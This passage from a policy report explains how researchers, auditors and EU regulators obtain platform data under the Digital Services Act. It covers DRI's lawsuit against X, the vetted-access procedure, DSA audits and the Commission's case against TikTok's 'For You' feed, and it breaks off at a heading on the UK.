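The Commission does not rule on individual refusals, and its case against X took two years, which is too slow for someone studying an upcoming election. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit that researches online debate around elections, went to court instead. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) describe the lawsuit in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. One of them works for DRI and the other two work for the civil rights group that supported its case.

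DRI's first attempt, over data on a German election, failed because the court thought DRI had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. German courts often expect applicants to act within a month or two. When DRI applied for data on the 2026 Hungarian election, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

The parties first disputed where DRI could sue. Under EU rules, people must usually sue a company where it is based, which for X and most other very large platforms is Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and few research groups could afford to lose. An exception lets people sue elsewhere over a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. A regional court in Berlin ruled that it had no jurisdiction, but on 17 February 2026 the city's Higher Regional Court overruled it, treating the denial of data as a tort. The higher court ordered X to give DRI access through its API, without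 quotas, until 30 June.

The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". It accepted that requesting public posts from three months before the vote to three months after it was proportionate.

The ruling does not bind other German courts, though they often follow higher courts, and judges in other countries could disagree about the tort exception. The case also suited an urgent order unusually well because the election date was fixed. A team studying how a feed affects teenagers' sleep would struggle to show that its request was urgent, and might have to use slower, more expensive proceedings.

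### Why public data reveal little about ranking

With the data it won, DRI could look for groups of accounts that posted the same message and count the reactions to those posts, but it could not tell whether X's recommender had pushed them towards undecided voters or shown them mostly to people who already agreed.

A more ambitious request has the same limit. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the group behind the tracker asked the largest platforms for a daily overview of viral posts, according to heise online (2025). The overview would be valuable to anyone following a rumour, but it would not show whether a post went viral because the recommender favoured it or because a celebrity shared it.

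Some of the missing information is already on users' devices. TikTok's website sends the browser 186 data fields, of which the research API provides 32. As on Instagram, many of the fields missing from the API record the platform's own decisions about a post. If the Commission adopted Bekavac and Palmieri's definition of public data, researchers could at least see which posts a platform had marked for demotion. They would also need generous quotas. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and someone collecting the comments on a few viral posts could use them all.

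Researchers can get closer to seeing what appears in users' feeds by scraping with test accounts. They have to apply under a different part of Article 40 to get the company's own records of what it showed real people and why.

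## How does vetted access to non-public data work in the EU?

Article 40(4) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers non-public data for research into systemic risks in the EU, or into how well platforms reduce those risks. Researchers ask the platform itself for public data, but a Digital Services Coordinator decides who gets non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure and took effect on 29 October 2025.

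Suppose three researchers at a Dutch university want to know what a video platform has learned from A/B tests on its recommendations to minors. They suspect that one change showed teenagers fewer extreme diet videos, and that the company dropped it because teenagers also spent less time on the app. They want the records of all such tests over two years, including what changed, how many teenagers were in each group, the result on every measure the company recorded, and whether it launched the change. The platform, like most of the largest ones, has its EU base in Ireland. (The example is invented.)

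### Applying for the data

The team applies through the Commission's online portal. One application covers both the researchers' status and the data they want, but the team needs a separate one for each platform, so comparing this platform with two rivals would take three applications.

Before applying, researchers can read the platform's data catalogue, which every very large platform must publish. It describes the data the platform holds and suggests how researchers might get access. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data it leaves out.

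Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator is its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide for applicants, lists seven conditions.

| Condition | What the team might provide |
|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | Employment contracts with the university |
| Independence from commercial interests | A signed declaration |
| Disclosure of funding | The source, amount and duration of each grant, including any still under review |
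| Data security, confidentiality and protection of personal data | A security plan and, if the data are about individuals, a legal basis for using them and an assessment of the privacy risks |
| Data and time frames that are necessary and proportionate | Reasons why the project needs two years of tests |
| A purpose related to systemic risks in the EU and measures against them | An explanation of how the tests bear on harm to minors |
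| Free publication of results | A commitment to publish within a reasonable time |

Non-profit groups can qualify if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, and the researchers can be anywhere in the world. Researchers without an affiliation to a research organisation can request only public data.

Applicants have to show that they are independent, so disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. The guide does not specify how recently a researcher may have taken a platform's money, which could matter a good deal in a field with so many ties to industry.

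The team can apply directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, or to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland. The Irish regulator decides either way, but it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator because it expects so many applications. It has 80 working days from submission, about 16 weeks, to send the platform a reasoned request or tell the team why it can't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date, and the delegated act puts no limit on the extension.

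### The platform's right to object

The reasoned request specifies which data the platform is to provide, how, and between which dates. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal, so other researchers could see that someone had asked for tests on minors and make a similar request to another company.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue that it does not have access to the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In the example, the company might say that it has deleted the older test results and that the newer ones would reveal how its ranking works.

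The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. It must consider whether the company has supported its claim about the deleted results and whether the loss is permanent. On trade secrets, it must weigh how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how far the security measures would reduce it. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify tighter conditions.

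If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The coordinator can decline. If it accepts, the platform pays, and the researchers take part only if the coordinator invites them. Mediation can last up to 40 working days, and if it fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

Both sides can also go to court. Matheson, an Irish law firm, advises that a platform may need to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request if it believes the researchers are not entitled to any data. If a platform ignores a request, the Commission is responsible for enforcing the law.

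Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, estimates that the whole process can take up to 150 working days, not counting delays. His total leaves out the 25 working days allowed for requesting mediation and appointing a mediator, so a fully contested request could take about eight months. He warns that researchers on fixed-term funding may not get their data until their money has run out.

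### Receiving the data

The coordinator also decides how the data reach the team. If the researchers asked only for the average results of each test, the platform could probably send them a file. If they also asked which videos each teenager had watched, the coordinator could require a secure environment, where they can analyse the data but not take them away.

The platform or a third party can run that environment. Whoever runs it must provide enough computing power and keep logs that identify each user. A platform that runs it will therefore have a record of how its critics worked.

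Platforms must also supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. They can't impose deletion rules or restrict the use of standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request includes those limits. These rules are a clear improvement on the terms of Meta's and TikTok's research tools.

The rules are stricter about checking and reusing the data. The team cannot share them with the peer reviewers of its paper or use them for another project, according to Coimisiún na Meán. Adding a colleague later or getting more time requires a new application. Another group that wanted to check the findings would have to make its own application, which could take months.

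### What researchers can ask for

Researchers who meet the conditions can request any type of data. The delegated act's examples include what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and records of changes to moderation systems. They also include "the results of A/B tests", so the example request is within the law's scope.

The wording refers to tests of new features before deployment. A platform might argue that this excludes holdback tests, which continue after launch, but the list only gives examples of what researchers can request.

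The delegated act covers data that platforms hold and does not mention new experiments. It accepts that a platform may be unable to provide data because they do not exist, and a platform could give that reason if asked for the results of an experiment it has never run. Researchers could propose an experiment, but they probably could not force a platform to run it.

Getting data for a new analysis of an old experiment is harder. Suppose the platform tested a ranking change on users of all ages but never calculated the results for teenagers. The team could request each user's age, test group and viewing record and do the calculation itself. But it would then be asking for sensitive records about a very large number of people instead of averages, and it would find it much harder to prove that it needed the data and could keep them secure.

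*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in meetings with several companies, representatives were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion from the platforms was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. This could produce new experiments, which the law probably cannot, but the company would control the tests. Pierri and colleagues liken it to the "independence by permission" of the 2020 election studies.

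### The undefined word "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies can exploit this gap by defining the word narrowly to suit themselves. (A floating signifier is a term that different groups define differently.) She analysed the legal texts, the data catalogues that platforms began publishing in November 2025, and ten responses to the consultation on the draft act, covering 15 of the 25 very large platforms at the time.

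Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Together, these positions would have left researchers very little to request. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data, for instance by building new logging tools.

The definition matters to the Dutch team because the team's question is partly about why a platform made a decision. A spreadsheet might show that a change reduced teenagers' exposure to diet videos by 10% and their time on the app by 1%, but the reason managers rejected the change would be in a memo or a chat thread. Van de Kerkhof thinks it is unclear whether the delegated act covers internal policy documents or information that a platform infers about its users.

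Coimisiún na Meán's guide supports a broad reading, since it allows requests for "any type of data". But the guide is not binding, and a company could challenge that reading in court. For now, a team would be wise to request the memo and the test results separately, so that a dispute over one is less likely to delay the other.

### The first year of applications

Demand has been modest. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most wanted data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. X alone received far more applications for public data in the first two months of its scheme.

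Interest in non-public data is probably greater than the 49 applications suggest. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, 116 researchers answered its 2025 survey about their needs and obstacles. Many may be waiting to see how the first applicants fare.

*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying in May that nobody had yet obtained access, but that the process was improving. There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to Bruns's summary of Katrin Weller's talk. By then, roughly 80 working days had passed since the latest of the 49 applications, so the coordinators had presumably refused them, asked for more information or extended the deadline. Weller said that coordinators often go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approval.

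The rules for applicants are also still changing. Coimisiún na Meán published the first version of its guidance in February and had reached the third by December.

### A rejected request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed*, by two of the applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi, is the best public account of a refusal. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election and measure the risks of making money from political content. Hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams on TikTok had apparently helped some candidates reach more people.

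They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's API, and for non-public material, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 Coimisiún na Meán turned them down for failing five of the seven conditions:

- They had not proved their status as researchers.
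- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not justified the data and the time frames.
- They had not explained what they could publish without compromising data protection.

Although the applicants worked full time at universities, they failed to prove their status because they had sent documents that were in neither English nor Irish. The Irish regulator assesses only those two languages, even when an application arrives through another country's coordinator.

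The other failings were more substantial. The team had prepared its security and data plans to the standard that had won it research grants, and two of its members had taken part in a European pilot on how Article 40 should work. If the team misjudged what the regulator wanted, less experienced applicants will probably do the same.

The regulator apparently accepted the team's funding disclosure and the purpose of its research. That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the money behind political content can count as a systemic risk. The team's problem was proving that it was fit to handle the data.

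Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a request for a legal decision that could be challenged in court. They also regret applying before the regulators had published much guidance, though they did so partly to test the process. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Teams from several universities may also need contracts that set out who is liable for a data leak.

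They defend the heavy burden of proof on the grounds that the data could expose some of Europe's most serious weaknesses. That is a fair argument for strict security checks but a poor reason to reject a university's paperwork over its language. The regulator could have asked for a translation, though it would still have had four other grounds for refusal.

### Why applications get stuck

Ireland's regulator is the bottleneck because it must assess most applications and then handle any objections from the companies. Incomplete applications make all applicants wait longer.

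Data security is a bigger obstacle for small teams. Weller's list of requirements included a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and compliance with international information security standards. Pierri and colleagues point out that universities' legal teams are small compared with those of the platforms. They add that researchers need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help that applying for data takes. If that continues, access may go mostly to researchers who already have plenty of money and support.

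Researchers must also describe the data they want without knowing what the company has. The companies' data catalogues should help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. According to Annabell, Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and APIs they already offered, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables that emphasise numerical measures. Zalando lists the widest range, including A/B tests, but it is an online clothing shop, so its data is of limited use for studying teenagers' video feeds.

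Van de Kerkhof compares a catalogue to a restaurant menu. Researchers can request data that isn't listed, but they have to guess what the platform holds. The Dutch team doesn't know how many tests the platform ran on minors or what it called them. If the team asks for everything, its request may be rejected as disproportionate, and if it names one kind of test, it could miss the one that matters. It might do better to request a list of tests before applying for the results, but that would mean going through the whole process twice.

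Leaks and court records can help outsiders make better guesses about what data to request. For example, a researcher could now ask for the full results of the TikTok time-limit test that the Kentucky complaint revealed. Weller also recommended work by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of data platforms hold internally.

Guesswork also weakens the safeguard against false objections. If a company says that the data do not exist, neither the researchers nor the coordinator can easily check, because data missing from an incomplete catalogue may still exist. The coordinator can consult independent experts, but they would also struggle to find out what data the company holds.

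If the data are available elsewhere, applicants also have to explain why that source is inadequate. The delegated act accepts poor quality or an unsuitable format as reasons. Researchers may therefore have to test a platform's API before they can ask for better data. For TikTok, they could cite the public videos already known to be missing from its API.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

The companies' privacy objection is strongest for records of what individuals watched, such as which diet videos the teenagers saw. In the consultation, Meta questioned whether researchers were competent to handle such data, and platforms wanted researchers to be accountable for mishandling it.

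The delegated act protects the data mainly by controlling who can use them and where. Applicants must identify the risks and explain how they will reduce them. The coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure environment and can withdraw access if they no longer meet the conditions. These safeguards are much stronger than those in place before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

A platform also can't refuse a request simply by citing the GDPR. Under the delegated act, a platform that hands over personal data in response to a reasoned request is meeting a legal obligation, which is a valid basis for processing the data under the GDPR. Researchers still need their own legal basis for processing it.

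Transferring data outside the EU is riskier. Van de Kerkhof worries that a government could pressure a university to hand over the data, and he doubts that coordinators have clear enough powers to reject an application for that reason. The draft act required them to seek advice from data protection authorities, but the final version only allows them to.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) may encourage them to ask anyway. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final text in September 2026. The guidelines have no section on researcher access, so they do not settle the dispute over these requests. But they call on authorities to consult each other when one examines compliance with rules that the other supervises. That could apply to a coordinator judging how a foreign university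 would handle teenagers' viewing records, though another round of consultation could further delay an already slow process.

The risk to security and trade secrets depends largely on what the researchers request. A company has good reason to guard its rules for catching spam. The average result of a test run on teenagers two years ago would be far less useful to a rival or an attacker, though it could be very embarrassing. Coordinators will have to distinguish harm to a company's security from harm to its reputation, and the company will know much more about both than they do.

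Besides using the amendment process, some platforms may threaten legal action. Pierri and colleagues say that in their meetings, some companies alluded to possible legal action against researchers and non-profits. Even if such a case failed, the cost of defending it could discourage a university from applying.

### The 2026 evaluation of the DSA

On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on how the whole DSA is working. The evaluation will cover the reporting of illegal content, complaint handling and out-of-court disputes, among other subjects (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026). It will also consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement (Scott, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, 2026), which gives researchers a chance to raise the problems with Article 40.

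They have six weeks to respond, including the Christmas holidays, and Scott expects the exercise to change little. The Commission must finish its review by November 2027, but the call for evidence closes in mid-January. Applicants can already describe the delays and paperwork, but they will have little to say about the quality of the data unless approvals come very quickly.

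## What do mandatory audits and regulators examine?

Auditors and regulators can already get the non-public data that researchers are still waiting for. The DSA requires very large platforms to open their records to an auditor every year, and it lets the Commission demand documents, data and explanations. But the auditor only checks whether the company has complied with the law, and the Commission only looks for breaches it can prove.

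### The yearly cycle

Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, including how its recommender system influences them. It must also do this before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender system.

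Article 37 adds an independent audit, also at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the work. If the auditor finds fault, it recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a written response. The platform can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and says what it will do instead. The risk assessment and the audit report become public, as the European Ombudsman notes, but the platform can remove confidential information first.

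The public learns about problems late. According to Google, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) finished its second round of audits on 27 August 2025, covering the year from 1 June 2024. A ranking change made at the start of that period would have been almost 15 months old by then, and Google still had three months to publish the audits.

### Explaining the feed and offering one without profiling

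Two articles deal specifically with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several feeds, it must let users switch between them easily from the place where the feed appears. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict characteristics such as someone's interests or behaviour.

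Neither article requires a platform to publish its weights. A platform could truthfully tell users that comments count for more than likes whether a comment counted 1.2 times as much as a like or 15 times as much. In the earlier example, the holiday photo would rank above the jab at a politician with the first weight and below it with the second.

An auditor could test compliance with Article 38 fairly directly. With profiling off, two accounts in the same country should get much the same feed even if their viewing histories are very different. Compliance with Article 27 is harder to test, because the help page shows only that an explanation exists. The auditor has to compare that explanation with the running system to decide whether it is accurate and includes everything important.

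The law leaves the choice between such methods largely to auditors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, compared how platforms and auditors handled the two articles in the first round. It concluded that an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines key terms. It also criticised how little platforms and auditors reported about their data, measures and methods. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who reviewed audit reports on recommender transparency, the profiling of minors and targeted advertising, observe that little is known about how well these audits ensure compliance.

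The audits also leave out some obligations. The first audit of YouTube, which Google (2024) published, did not cover the paragraph of Article 40 that obliges platforms to explain their algorithms to regulators. The audit excluded some provisions because they did not apply until the Commission acted. That is reasonable, since a company can't answer a request that nobody has made, but it means that a clean audit may not show how the company would respond to one.

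The 2025 audit of Google Play, published by Google (2025), begins with a report by Google's management and a list of the DSA's provisions with management's own determinations about them. EY's report follows. This arrangement is familiar in accounting, where a company makes a statement and the auditor tests it, but it works less well if management didn't think to address the important question.

### Independence rules and testing methods

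Article 37 bars some obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor cannot have sold the platform non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit began, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it ends. It cannot audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

A company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a fairly critical report in 2024. X hired the accounting firm BDO for the next round, while every other platform kept its auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the switch, such as price, but it could still discourage auditors from criticizing large clients they want to keep.

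The Commission set out the testing methods in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. They can examine a platform's internal controls, analyse its data and documents, and run tests, including experiments on its algorithms. The platform must give them access to the relevant data, staff and premises.

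Suppose a platform says that it reviews every ranking change for risks to minors before launch. An auditor could interview the staff responsible, read the written procedure and check 25 randomly chosen changes for a signed review. If one change in ten had skipped the review, the auditor would have only about a 7% chance of missing the problem. These checks would give good evidence about whether the reviews took place, but the auditor would need a different method, such as running test accounts, to find out whether the reviews kept harmful videos away from teenagers.

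The auditors' backgrounds may favour checks of records and controls. FTI Consulting (2024) lists an information systems specialist and a forensic accountant among the senior staff on its audit of X. They are well suited to that work, but judging how a feed affects a fourteen-year-old takes different skills.

Platforms also influence the standard auditors judge them by. Before the audit, a platform must tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the more useful disclosures in the first round, because they show how much the company expected of itself. An auditor can say that a benchmark is too low but has no official figure to replace it with, because the DSA does not specify, for example, how many diet videos in a row are too many.

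### What the grades mean

The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or suggests improvements. A single negative grade makes the overall grade negative.

This makes the results look both better and worse than they are. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms under the DSA, compared the first two rounds of these audits.

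| Grade for individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, however, 19 of 21 platforms got a negative overall grade, as KPMG staff report in Compact (2026). The figures are compatible, because if an auditor graded 50 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of failing, 95% of platforms would fail overall. A negative overall grade therefore doesn't show whether a platform has one faulty complaint form or a dangerous feed. The percentages can hide a serious failure, because they count a duty to publish a contact address the same as a duty to protect children.

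Auditors also say least about the areas where the Commission has the strongest suspicions. According to the DSA Observatory, EY, Deloitte and KPMG tried to establish a norm of withholding judgment on areas the Commission was already investigating, but FTI broke it by giving X negative grades in such areas, including X's handling of systemic risks. Anyone relying on an audit for an independent view of the most disputed questions could find no answer, though there is a case for restraint because the Commission can compel evidence that an auditor may never see.

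The only platform with a fully positive grade in the second round of audits was Stripchat, a pornography site. By April 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found Stripchat, Pornhub and two other pornography sites in breach of the DSA for failing to protect minors, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026). Stripchat's audit gave the public no warning of this finding. The auditor may have worked to an older and looser standard, because the Commission relied on guidelines on protecting minors that it published in July 2025.

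### The 2026 reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most of the platforms now assess themselves against those guidelines. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 will get onto the platform and that criminals will recruit minors there. Some companies had not yet published their reports when the article appeared on 1 December.

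Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that verification would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and graded the company negative on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub's concerns have some basis, since many adults would hesitate to show identification to a pornography site. FTI can repeat its finding every year, but only the Commission can fine the company or order it to change.

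The reports also contain many numbers that are hard to interpret. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If there were 80 million in total, TikTok labelled about 95% of them, but if there were 800 million, it labelled less than 10%.

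In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly treats this as a problem with images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether Grok, X's own chatbot, generated such images. A company that writes its own risk assessment can omit the risk that reflects worst on it, or attribute that risk to others.

Civil society groups have criticized the assessments for some time. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed the first three rounds, from 2023 to 2025, for EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). It found five major gaps and judged the assessments unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form.

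### Why a compliant platform can still be harmful

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment illustrates the difference between following a procedure and keeping users safe. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the assessment handles "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for a run of similar videos that break no rules but may harm someone who watches a lot of them.

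TikTok acknowledges the risk of repeated exposure and recognises that its recommender system can narrow what people see, but it doesn't rate that risk separately. It groups repeated exposure with other "Online Engagement Risks", such as dangerous challenges and social comparison, and rates the category as a whole. It rates severity as "Medium-High", probability as "Likely", and the risk that remains after its safeguards as "Medium". Isola found little information on how often the feed followed one video with similar ones, or whether the videos became more extreme.

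The main safeguard is "dispersion", which uses models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates. It supports the "Medium" rating by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that these removals are irrelevant to dispersion, which deals with videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also reports how many people used its safety tools, but not whether the tools helped them.

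An auditor who checks only whether a platform follows its own rule would give a weak rule and a stricter one the same grade if the platform complied with both. In a hypothetical example, a platform forbids showing two diet videos in a row. An auditor checks 10,000 feeds, finds no violations and gives the platform a positive grade. A girl who watches 200 videos a day could still see 100 about dieting, because every second one is allowed. If the platform instead limited diet videos to one in ten, she would see at most 20.

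Article 35 requires measures to be effective, so an auditor could insist on evidence of how they affect users. The best evidence would usually be an A/B test of the safeguard. But the platform has to have run that test, and the auditor has to know enough to ask for it.

### What regulators can demand

Under Article 40, the Commission and the national coordinator where the platform is based can demand any data they need to check compliance, so the Commission does not have to rely on what a company chooses to put in its risk assessment. Both can also make the platform explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender system. Unlike vetted researchers, they don't have to propose a research project or wait for approval.

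Other articles give the Commission further powers:

- It can order a company to supply information, and fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for answers that are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It can interview people who agree to talk.
- It can inspect a company's premises, copy records, and require staff to explain its algorithms and business practices on the spot.
- It can order a company to keep documents that might otherwise disappear, and bring in outside experts to examine its systems.

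In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommender system until the end of that year. It also asked for internal documentation on the system and access to some of X's commercial APIs. Retention orders are particularly useful for studying ranking because engineers change the formula often and have little reason to record every version, though an order can't recover anything the company has already deleted.

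The Commission can use these powers to obtain much of the evidence researchers lack, including the results of past experiments and managers' messages about them. But it collects this evidence to build a legal case, and most of it stays confidential. A researcher studying how a feed affects sleep, for example, will learn something from the investigation only if the Commission needed to prove that effect and then published the evidence.

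In 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, for poor risk assessment alone, which the European Commission (2026) called "a particularly serious infringement". The fine gives companies a reason to write thorough assessments, but it may also make their lawyers as wary of risk assessments as they are of internal research.

### The case against TikTok's recommender system

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. The proceedings covered the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations, along with age checks, minors' privacy, advertising and research access, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. The Commission has dealt with these subjects separately.

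| Preliminary finding | Subject | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Archive of adverts | Closed in December 2025 after TikTok made binding commitments |
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | No final decision |
| February 2026 | Addictive design, such as endless scrolling | No final decision |
| July 2026 | Minors' accounts | No final decision |
| November 2026 | Rabbit holes in the "For You" feed | TikTok can now reply |

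Two of the earlier findings also touched on ranking. In February the European Commission said TikTok needed to adapt its recommender system and disable endless scrolling over time, and in July it said TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the "For You" feed. The finding of 6 November is the first to focus on how content is selected for the feed. Officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform.

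According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more such videos the feed recommends, even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes this can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. It accuses TikTok of assessing the risk inadequately and doing too little to reduce it.

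Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including ones from trends such as "what I eat in a day". The Commission's case is about what happens to someone who gets hundreds of these videos, though a single one is probably harmless to most people.

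The Commission found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The last finding fits Mozilla's experiment with a similar button on YouTube.

One official said investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That makes sense in this case because they could show that a safeguard fails by observing what the feed delivers with the safeguard on, much as a sock-puppet audit does. TikTok's own assessment lacked such observations and counted removed videos and users of safety tools.

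The evidence of harm is harder to judge from outside. Officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents independent researchers from checking the results. Researchers can analyze videos to show that a feed is repetitive, but not that the repetition makes people ill.

TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission could gather. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review. According to the report, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but left about 10% of its users without them as a control group. The group included an American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case cannot establish how the feed affects teenagers in general. But if TikTok chose the group at random, its data would show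 how much the changes reduced repeated exposure, and possibly whether they improved well-being.

TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, and to stop using viewing time as a signal. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) adds that TikTok would have to test its algorithm regularly, though the Commission has not explained what those tests should involve. The tests would be important because nobody knows what effects such a feed would have. In Milli and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower ratings to posts from political opponents. A teenager with an eating disorder might explicitly ask for diet videos.

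Before a decision, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, as IT-Online explained after the February finding. TikTok could also offer binding commitments, as it did over its archive of adverts. Peers notes that if the Commission confirms the breach, it can order changes as well as impose a fine. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, puts the maximum fine, 6% of turnover, at around €10 billion, which implies a turnover of about €167 billion. The turnover figure can only be an estimate, because neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its revenue.

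Even a fine would not change the feed immediately. Temu, for example, had until 28 August to submit an action plan. The Board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide on the plan and set a deadline for carrying it out. The DSA sets no deadline for deciding whether to impose a fine, and the TikTok proceedings have already lasted more than two and a half years. The Commission could impose interim measures if it saw a risk of serious harm to users.

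Officials accept that other platforms also lead users into rabbit holes. The Commission has been investigating this effect on Instagram since May 2024, but had made no preliminary finding there when it announced its preliminary finding against TikTok. In September 2026, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

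## What access exists in the UK, the US and China?

The EU is unusual in giving researchers a legal route to non-public data. The UK has passed a law that could create one, and a bill before the US Congress would do the same. China requires companies to tell the state about their algorithms but gives independent researchers no right to examine them.

| Measure | Who gets access | To what | Main purpose | Status |
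|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Independent researchers | Whatever future regulations specify | Online safety | In force, but with no regulations by September 2026 |
| US: Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Approved researchers, with some information for everyone | Approved datasets and public disclosures | Public-interest research | A bill, not a law |
| US: Minnesota's law on social media manipulation | Everyone | Explanations of ranking and results of some experiments | Informing users | Took effect in July 2025 |
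| US: TikTok joint venture | The venture and its security partner, Oracle | The app's source code | Preventing foreign manipulation | Operating since January 2026 |
| China: rules on algorithmic recommendation | The state, with summaries for everyone | Filings about each algorithm | Control of content and consumer protection | In force since March 2022 |

### The UK's unused power

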